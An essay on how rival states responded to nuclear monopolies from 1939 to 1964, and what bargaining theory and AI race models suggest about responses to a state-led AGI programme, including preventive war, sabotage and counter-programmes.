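# How Rival States Responded to Nuclear Monopolies, and What This Suggests for State-Led AGI Programmes

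## Nuclear monopolies, state-led AGI programmes and the responses open to a rival

A nuclear monopoly exists when one state has nuclear weapons and its rivals have none. The United States held the only worldwide monopoly, from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Narrower monopolies, within one region or one rivalry, have lasted much longer. States facing a nuclear monopoly built their own bombs, spied, bargained, or accepted it, and governments on both sides sometimes considered war.

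That history now also interests people who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some of them expect the first state to build AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large and lasting enough to let it impose its preferred outcomes on everyone else. If a government set out to build AGI first, its rivals would have to decide how to respond, and the nuclear case is the closest available precedent.

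### The first nuclear powers

Five states tested nuclear weapons in the first two decades.

| State | First test | Place |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | New Mexico |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | Kazakhstan |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | Monte Bello Islands, Australia |
| France | 13 February 1960 | Algerian Sahara |
| China | 16 October 1964 | Xinjiang |

The United States lost its global nuclear monopoly in 1949, but it kept one relative to China, which had no bomb of its own for another fifteen years. It therefore helps to define monopoly within a particular rivalry. The state that has the weapon is the monopoly holder, and the rival that lacks it and must decide how to respond is the challenger.

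Israel is missing from the table because it has never acknowledged having or testing nuclear weapons. Historians generally date its first usable devices to around the Six-Day War of 1967. No other state in the Middle East has acquired nuclear weapons since, so Israel's undeclared regional monopoly has lasted more than ten times as long as the American one.

A monopoly on nuclear weapons does not automatically bring a decisive advantage. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs, and during the American monopoly the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. To be on equal terms, a challenger needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, which usually comes years after its first test.

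### What a challenger can do

The obvious response to a rival's bomb is a counter-programme, in which a state tries to build what its rival has or is seeking, as the Soviet Union and China both did. States tend to combine this with espionage because stolen designs save time. Soviet intelligence had sources inside the American project well before the first test.

Denial means keeping a rival from the materials, equipment or knowledge it needs by measures short of war. It mostly suits the side that is ahead. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, closed off American nuclear secrets even to Britain, whose scientists had helped to make the bomb. A challenger can also use denial if it controls an ore or a component that the leader cannot easily get elsewhere.

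A rival can go further and sabotage a programme, using covert or limited action, by cyber or physical means, to damage or delay it. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which wrecked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2010. Some analysts expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and think the threat of sabotage can deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

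A challenger can also bargain, offering restraint or threatening to build in order to win security guarantees, aid or limits on the other side. In 1994, for example, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, though the deal later collapsed.

Finally, a state can accept the monopoly, which need not mean submitting to the state that holds it. Egypt fought Israel with conventional arms in 1973, six years after Israel probably acquired its first nuclear devices. Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979 and ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, giving up the option of a bomb.

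States combine these responses and switch between them. Much the same responses apply to AI. A counter-programme would mean training one's own frontier models, espionage would include stealing a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and denial would mean withholding advanced chips.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

The remaining response is open force, which can be preventive or pre-emptive. A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though no attack by the rival is imminent. An attack is pre-emptive if the state launches it because it believes the rival is about to strike.

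Israel supplies an example of both preventive and pre-emptive attack. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. The raid was preventive, because the Israeli government feared what Iraq might do with a bomb years later and no Iraqi attack was imminent. On 5 June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, after Egypt moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. This is the textbook case of pre-emption, although historians still argue about whether Egypt meant to attack.

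Politicians blur the distinction between preventive and pre-emptive attacks, often because pre-emption is easier to justify as self-defence. The Bush administration, for instance, justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq as pre-emption, though by the usual definition it was prevention.

Pre-emption and prevention also have different causes. The motive for pre-emption disappears if the crisis passes, but the motive for prevention can persist through years of calm because it comes from what political scientists call a commitment problem. Even if a rising state sincerely promises not to exploit its future strength, nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight before then.

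### Who attacks whom

At the time of the Osirak raid, Israel had nuclear weapons and Iraq did not, so Israel was attacking to keep its monopoly. The raid therefore does not show whether a state that is behind would attack to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly, as China would be doing if it struck an American AGI project.

Attacking is riskier for a challenger than for a monopoly holder. The monopoly holder strikes a weaker opponent and can threaten to use nuclear weapons if the opponent hits back, whereas the challenger strikes a state that is already ahead and, if the attack fails, has made an enemy of a country that will soon have the weapon. But the challenger also has more to fear from waiting. If it does nothing and its own programme fails, it faces the monopoly with no deterrent, while a monopoly holder that does nothing ends up with a rival it can still deter.

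Most of the nuclear evidence on preventive attack concerns action by the monopoly holder against a rival. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and some Americans in the late 1940s talked of war with the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. There are few examples of a state attacking a rival's programme because the rival was ahead. The closest may be from 1943, when Britain and the United States attacked the heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway because they feared a German bomb. But nobody had the weapon yet, the countries were already at war, and the Allies turned out to be well ahead. No state attacked the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the first bombs. The nuclear record therefore offers the least evidence on the question that matters most for AGI, which is whether a state that is behind would attack the leader's programme.

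### What would make an AGI programme state-led

A programme is state-led if a government directs, funds or controls it. Private development does not count if a government only regulates it or buys its products.

The Manhattan Project was state-led even though companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and ran much of it. The US Army directed it, the government owned the plants, and Congress paid about $2 billion, mostly without knowing what for. Whether a programme is state-led depends less on who does the work than on who chooses the goal and who can use or withhold the result. A defence ministry that buys access to a commercial chatbot has neither power, so its purchase does not make the chatbot's development state-led.

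Many arrangements fall between these, such as subsidised electricity, government security staff inside a laboratory, and official vetting of releases. A challenger may not care much exactly where a rival's companies fall on this scale, since a government can requisition what its firms have built.

Definitions of AGI also differ. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The paper uses "superintelligence" only for something far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. The best-known proposal for a government programme sets a higher bar for AGI. It comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. The USCC's *Comprehensive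 List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A programme that met this definition would have built something close to superintelligence.

### The United States in December 2026

The USCC's first recommendation in 2024 was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed giving the government broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders American manufacturers must fill first. By the standard above, this programme would be state-led, with companies in the role that DuPont had in the Manhattan Project.

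The commissioners approved the report unanimously, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024). But the commission only advises, and it is known for hawkish proposals, as ThePrint noted. No such programme had publicly begun by December 2026.

The government does have the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It is often compared with the Manhattan Project. Even before the launch, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, gives the phrase as an example of how common the comparison has become in government.

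The mission's stated purpose is much more modest. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The department does not list AGI among the mission's aims. In its first year, the mission started 297 research projects at 369 institutions and brought one new supercomputer, Lux, into operation. One project applies AI to the design, licensing and running of nuclear power plants. Another is meant to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in a day.

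The Genesis Mission's funding supports the same conclusion. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for work related to the mission. Around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion in total, and companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing power and access to their models. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding". He has also had to rebut reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

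In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force for coordinating federal policy, though its name suggests a crash programme. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026), it will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Neither account mentions a laboratory or a budget for building models.

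The name is also confusing because Trump has tried to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", as the Associated Press explained. The Energy Department now writes "SI" where it once wrote "AI". In official American documents of late 2026, the term often simply means AI.

Private firms still lead AI development. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, well over a thousand times the Senate's figure for Genesis. Gibbons points out that the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release a powerful model, whereas only the president can order a nuclear launch. AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House a week before Trump announced the task force, but it left the industry largely to police itself. The public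 evidence suggests that the United States has a state programme that uses AI, while private firms race to build AGI. That evidence could miss a secret state programme, since the Manhattan Project was secret until the bombing of Hiroshima.

### China in December 2026

The Chinese state is more closely involved with its AI industry, though observers describe the relationship differently. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) lists "frugal innovation", "self-reliance" and state control among the usual labels.

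The Chinese state's involvement in AI does not necessarily amount to a state AGI programme. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and public services. That is the purpose of the national "AI Plus" initiative. Robotics and other physical uses of AI are a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI, but they have far less computing power and capital than their American competitors. Alibaba's investment plan, one of the largest, is for $53 billion over three years.

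The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took a darker view in a joint report of November 2026 on Chinese AI models. It found that China's release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, backed by state policy and capital. The committee is hardly neutral, and its chairmen open the report with a comparison to Huawei. Even so, its finding is compatible with Chan's testimony, because a government can pay to spread its companies' models around the world without directing an attempt at AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

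The closest thing China has to a Manhattan Project is its drive to build a largely self-sufficient semiconductor supply chain, a comparison Chan also made. That drive sped up sharply after the United States restricted exports. Domestic suppliers had nearly 41% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. Manufacturing is the weak point, because Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and must use older ones, which raises costs and produces more defective chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

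## Theory: when a state attacks a rising rival, and when it races instead

Nobody knows from experience how a rival would respond to a state-led AGI programme, but political scientists have a well-developed theory of why states attack rivals that are growing stronger, and when they would do better to wait. More recent models of an AGI race deal with a different choice, whether to speed up one's own work despite the risks.

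### Why a promise is not enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. A state with a 70% chance of winning a disputed province could accept about 70% of it and avoid the war. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that rational governments sometimes miss such settlements partly because each side knows things the other does not and has reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders felt almost sure of winning, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to fight.

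Another part of his answer is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even if both governments agree about who would win. To avoid war, a weak state that is growing stronger must offer its rival at least as much as the rival expects to gain by fighting now. Victory would benefit the rival for many years, so the rising state may not be able to hand over enough today and may have to promise more later. But nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong, so the rival attacks if what it can get today is not enough.

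Here the declining state fears a bad peace rather than a later attack. Fearon pointed out that the United States fought Iraq in 1991 because an Iraq that dominated the oil market would have had great leverage over it, not because it expected an Iraqi invasion. Similarly, German and Austrian leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would get its way in the Balkans even if it never attacked them. Russia could have promised restraint there, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it would have been worth little. A challenger could reason the same way about a rival's AGI programme without believing that the rival planned to invade.

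### A worked example

Two states dispute something worth 1 per year, for ever. Both discount future benefits by a factor d per year. If d = 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit this year, and the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − d) = 10. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ this year and p₂ in any later year. The winner takes the whole prize for ever, and fighting imposes a one-time loss of c on the declining state.

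If the declining state fights now, it can expect

p₁/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits, the most it can get this year is 1, which it gets if the rising state concedes everything. From next year the rising state will offer only just enough to prevent a war, so the declining state will receive exactly what a war would then be worth to it, p₂/(1 − d) − c. That comes a year later, so it counts for d times as much. Waiting is therefore worth at most

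1 + d × [p₂/(1 − d) − c].

The declining state fights if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition

p₁ − d·p₂ > (1 − d) + (1 − d)²·c.

This is Fearon's condition, except that he wrote it in terms of the rising state's chances. The left side grows with the expected loss of power. The right side reflects the cost of war and the most that the rising state can hand over at once.

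If d = 0.9, c = 2 and p₁ = 0.7, the right side is 0.12. If the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 0.3, the left side is 0.43 and it fights, because war is worth 5 to it and waiting is worth at most 1.9. If its chance will only drop to 0.65, the left side is 0.115 and it waits, because waiting can now bring up to 5.05. The threshold is about 0.644, so a drop of six percentage points is enough to cause a war.

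That seems far too warlike, since relative power often shifts by more than this without a war. Powell (2006) noted in *War as a Commitment Problem* that such results arise partly because a one-time loss becomes trivial beside benefits that last forever. In his version, war permanently destroys a share of the prize, and the declining state makes the offers, so in peace it keeps what war would have destroyed. Very patient states fight only if the shift in the probability of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives, exceeds the share destroyed. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the shift must be more than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough.

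Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when power shifts within a single period by more than the states would save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size, because if power shifts slowly, the states can adjust their terms a little each year and the rising state never has to promise much in advance. This is one reason people who expect AGI to arrive suddenly worry more about war than people who expect better software to spread gradually.

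He also showed that pre-emptive war can follow the same logic. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which suddenly shifts power toward the opponent.

### Nuclear retaliation and the size of the stakes

Now let c = 50, to represent nuclear retaliation. War is worth 7 − 50 = −43 to the declining state, and giving up the whole prize forever is worth 0, so it does not fight, however far its power is about to fall. The condition above no longer applies at this cost, because it would make the state's later share negative, and a state can always concede everything instead. With p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.3, the declining state does not fight if war costs it 6 or more.

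This result depends on the stakes. If the prize were worth 10 a year instead of 1, war would be worth 70 − 50 = 20 and waiting at most 10, so the state would fight even at a cost of 50. A government might see the stakes as this high if it expected a rival's AGI to threaten its survival. It might also doubt that its rival would retaliate with nuclear weapons. If an attack in the original example costs 2 without nuclear retaliation and 50 with it, attacking is better than waiting as long as the chance of retaliation is below about 8%.

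Fearon doubts that AGI would raise the stakes this far. In his essay in the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not give a state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its missiles. Nobody could test either one under real conditions, and the nuclear power could respond with decoys, random movements or other means of delivery. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that lost the race could still deter an invasion, so waiting would be less frightening and attacking would still be very dangerous.

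Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A government could attack because it feared losing its deterrent, even if no AGI could take it away. The worked example also depends on beliefs, since p₂ and the value of the prize are the declining state's expectations. Nuclear planners could at least count warheads, whereas estimates of how AGI would affect a state's power differ enormously.

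### When war does not settle the matter

The example's most important assumption is that war settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that the standard theory does not explain how fighting solves a commitment problem unless it destroys one of the states. If the loser survives, it can start to grow again, and its promises will be no more credible than before.

The objection applies especially to attacks on weapons programmes. Bombing a reactor or a data centre usually just delays the rival, and the attacker then faces the same choice again. In the first example, where p₂ = 0.3, suppose the attacker loses 2 by attacking and delays the shift in power by two years. During those years it would hold at most the whole prize, instead of the 0.1 a year it would otherwise receive. That gain is worth about 1.5 today, which is less than the loss from attacking. A state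 would choose a strike that merely delays its rival if it stood to lose little by striking, and this favours sabotage over open war.

The theory makes several other assumptions that matter for AGI. Each state acts as one person would, knows the odds of winning and is neutral about risk. The shift in power arrives on a known date, whatever anyone does. The rising state cannot slow down or give away some of its strength, although Fearon noted that it might want to do so to avoid an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which applies Powell's reasoning to AI, adds that a state's present behaviour may reveal little about how it would act with far more power.

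The rising state also has no reason to start a war, because it grows stronger by waiting. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war anyway. The theory is therefore little help in predicting whether a state that was ahead in developing AGI would attack before it had finished.

### When the programme is hidden

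Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If a rival could see the investment perfectly, it would attack before the new weapons were ready. The rising state would know this and would not invest, so the threat of preventive war would keep the peace without anyone carrying it out.

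War becomes possible when a state can hide what it is doing. It may be tempted to build a weapon in secret and present its rivals with the finished product. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. They can easily attack a state that is building nothing, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Saddam Hussein no longer had. According to Debs and Monteiro, such mistakes become more likely as preventive war becomes more effective. This is probably because an effective threat deters most real programmes, so a larger share of the remaining suspicions are false.

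An AGI programme would be partly visible. Satellites can photograph data centres and power stations, but not a better training method, and a government could run a secret project on a company's existing computers. By this argument, a secret state programme would be more dangerous than an open one, though openness only helps if the rival can credibly threaten to attack, because otherwise the leader can carry on openly.

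### Strong targets, weak targets and the balance of power

That threat is much less credible against a strong state than against a weak one. A war against a strong state takes more lives and money and is harder to win, so its adversary may prefer to accept the new weapon. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) explains who gets the bomb partly by how strong a state is relative to its adversaries and how well its allies protect it. A weak state without a protector may badly want nuclear weapons but not dare to build them. The Soviet Union could build them because stopping it would have required another huge war.

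Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, argues that preventive conflict is more likely when power is very unequal at the start, because a smaller shift is then enough to make bargaining fail. Scholars have long considered the most dangerous moment to be when a rising state is about to overtake the leader. The worked example fits Schub's argument. With c = 2, a state that starts with an even chance of winning fights only if it expects that chance to drop by at least about eight percentage points, while one that starts with a 95% chance needs to expect a drop of only about three.

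The result is strengthened because wars against weak opponents tend to bring smaller losses, and because leaders may put extra value on near-certain victory. Schub tested the prediction on cases where states expected a rival's pursuit of nuclear weapons to shift the balance of power, and found strong support for it. The risk of attack was greatest when a dominant power faced a rising state with weak conventional forces, as Israel did with Iraq in 1981.

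If an American programme was about to produce AGI, China would be the declining state in the model. But China has nothing like the superiority over the United States that Israel had over Iraq, and it would be attacking a nuclear power with an enormous conventional military. Schub's evidence suggests that a preventive attack would be less likely here than in most of the nuclear cases, unless China's leaders believed they were about to lose everything.

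### When a state races instead

Besides going to war or conceding, the declining state could speed up its own programme, which would reduce the loss of power it expects and would usually cost much less than a war. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model only the decision whether to speed up.

Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one will build AGI. The winner receives A and the loser receives B, which is normally smaller. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose r, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between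 great powers.

Suppose a country's rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, the country raises its own chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, but it also brings about the cost r. It therefore accelerates if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > r.

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will bear r in any case. Accelerating then adds nothing to the danger, so it is always the better choice.

For example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. The left side of the condition is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. A country's expected payoffs for a low and a high shared cost are as follows.

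| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the paper's title. When the shared cost is 40, neither country wants to accelerate alone, but each would accelerate if it expected the other to. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will too. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise verification, which matters most once both governments think the dangers outweigh the advantage of being first.

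*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes building nuclear weapons from using them. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that builds alone can take something from its rival, but if both build, they only waste their money. Using them, once both sides can retaliate, is closer to the game in the right-hand column of the table.

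The AGI model's result depends heavily on what the loser gets. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, so the country that comes second still benefits from its rival's AGI. If a government expected defeat to mean subjugation, B might be −100, and the left side of the condition would rise from 24 to 60. The government would then accelerate even at a shared cost of 40. The same belief made war worthwhile in the earlier example, but racing carries much less risk of immediate nuclear retaliation.

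In a second version of the model, the countries choose their pace each round until one builds AGI, and they earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If AGI is far off, these interim earnings matter more than the final prize, and restraint is easier to sustain. With the shared cost at 10 and each country fixing its pace in advance, restraint holds only if the baseline pace earns more per round than accelerating alone, by at least about 1.6 if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is 10%, and by at least 14 if the chance is 50%. By this reasoning, an agreement to slow down becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer, even if the dangers have not changed.

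The model is simplified, as its authors acknowledge. It assumes that the countries are identical, have the same information and agree about the risks, that AGI is certain to arrive, and that a second country's acceleration does not add to the danger. It also leaves out companies with their own plans. The most serious omission for predicting how a rival would respond to a state-led programme is that neither country can spy on, sabotage or attack the other.

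*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds some of these options for the United States and China. The two would grow fastest by cooperating, but in the basic game each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Both therefore choose sabotage and end up poorer than if they had cooperated. Supporters of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage will be enough, but in Root's basic game the sabotage happens.

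Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated play can support restraint if AGI is probably far away.

Cooperation on non-proliferation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of the technology to others. But a two-player model cannot include a third country that could build AGI while the United States and China damage each other's programmes.

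## Counter-programmes: how states built their own bombs in answer to a rival's, 1939 to 1964

The first five nuclear powers all built the bomb at least partly because another state had one or seemed likely to get one. The United States feared a German bomb, but Germany gave up its attempt to build one just as the American programme began in earnest.

### The race against Germany

German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and physicists in several countries soon realised that it might make a bomb possible. Refugees from Nazi Europe, including Albert Einstein in the United States and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain, were among those who pressed hardest for action. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls worked out that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium highly enriched in its readily fissile isotope, while most physicists had assumed it would take tons. A British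 committee called MAUD confirmed the result in July 1941 and expected a bomb to take two or three years. Churchill decided to go ahead, and in October Roosevelt told his advisers to explore the idea, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. He had seen no intelligence on the German work and assumed that German scientists knew as much as he did. The warning helped his case for speeding up the American programme.

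At about the same time, Germany decided against a serious effort. Its scientists knew that a bomb was possible, but they thought it would be immensely difficult and that nobody else was likely to manage it. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. The German project concentrated on reactors. Holloway has seen an estimate that it employed about 1,000 people in all.

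The Allies found this out slowly. British intelligence, which had the better sources in Germany, concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no real progress towards a bomb. British officers could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not convinced, and replied in January 1944 that the Allies could not "afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while Germany might still have enough uranium. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a group of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the invading armies, reported that Germany had no bomb and would not get one soon. Groves still seems to have kept some doubts until the following spring, when Allied troops had seized the German scientists and their materials.

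Groves had a point, because failing to find a programme does not prove there isn't one, and a mistake could have been catastrophic. But Wellerstein notes that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything. The project did not slow as the German threat faded. Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos once it was clear there was no race.

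### Why Germany left the Manhattan Project alone

Germany was at war with the United States from December 1941 and would have had as much reason to attack the Manhattan Project as the Allies had to raid the Vemork plant in Norway, but German intelligence seems to have had almost no idea that the project existed.

Much of the evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. When the prisoners heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the American government. The recordings are hard to interpret because some of the men may have suspected they were being recorded, and others said very little.

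Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, gives more weight to a list of questions that Germany radioed to an agent in the United States in early 1945, without knowing that the FBI controlled him. The Germans asked where the Americans produced heavy water, which some reactors need, and how laboratories protected their workers from radiation. They did not ask about uranium enrichment. The huge American reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, did not use heavy water, so whoever wrote the questions knew very little about the American programme.

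The Germans missed some clues. One was that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed this in 1942 and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. German scientists believed they were ahead of everyone else and apparently saw no need to check. One German agent later claimed in a memoir that he had come to spy on the atomic project, but Wellerstein doubts it.

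The German case provides little evidence about whether a challenger would attack a leader's programme, because Germany never knew that it had a target. It qualifies Debs and Monteiro's argument that hidden programmes can provoke attacks on mere suspicion, since secrecy protected the Manhattan Project because Germany suspected nothing.

### The Soviet project before Hiroshima

Soviet leaders knew far more than German ones. In 1940 Soviet researchers first learned from a *New York Times* article how far foreign work had advanced, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. In 1941 the physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. That October John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, passed the MAUD report to Moscow.

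For almost a year, nobody in Moscow acted on the intelligence. The German army was approaching the city, and a bomb that might be ready in three years was no help. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap because the material seemed too good. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it, but he struggled to find staff during the war.

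In early 1945 the Soviet project was probably no bigger than the German one. By May the war in Europe was over and Soviet spies were reporting from inside Los Alamos, yet Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Despite good intelligence about the American project, Stalin started a crash programme only after the United States had shown that the bomb worked.

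### Stalin's crash programme

Holloway argues in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union. Stalin thought the Americans wanted to deprive him of gains in the Far East and to dictate the peace. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he signed a decree that gave a Special Committee under Beria control of all atomic work, from uranium mining to the bomb itself. The decree, issued by the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), barred other organisations from interfering or asking for information without permission. It also put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs.

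In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the western part of the country, but by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the atomic project in some way. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that about 200,000 of them were mining uranium in eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining at home. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Sarov, the site of the main weapons laboratory, disappeared from Soviet maps. Scientists and engineers there got three meals a day while most of the country depended on ration cards.

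Uranium was the most worrying shortage. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough, and Groves was trying to keep it from them. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to the Soviet Union, and in December Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. A Soviet team found another 100 tons hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved him a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviet Union discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in its own zone of Germany.

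If 100 tons of uranium saved a year, American efforts to deny the Soviet project uranium probably delayed it somewhat. Those efforts eventually failed because Groves was wrong to think uranium was scarce. Governments found it in many places once they had a strong reason to look.

### How much time the spies saved

The most valuable Soviet spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in August 1944. Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also warned that plutonium atoms split spontaneously too often for the simplest type of bomb, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of metal into another. The designers had to use implosion instead, squeezing the plutonium with surrounding explosives. Soviet physicists could not have discovered this problem themselves, because they had no plutonium to test.

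The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a congressional study of Fuchs and three others, estimated that espionage saved the Soviet programme 18 months or more. The committee argued that the American programme would have been at least 18 months further ahead if it had known early in the war what Moscow had learned by the end of 1945. The committee was guessing, since it knew almost nothing about the inside of the Soviet programme, but later research has not changed the figure much. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified American documents on the Soviet test, gives an estimate of a year or two.

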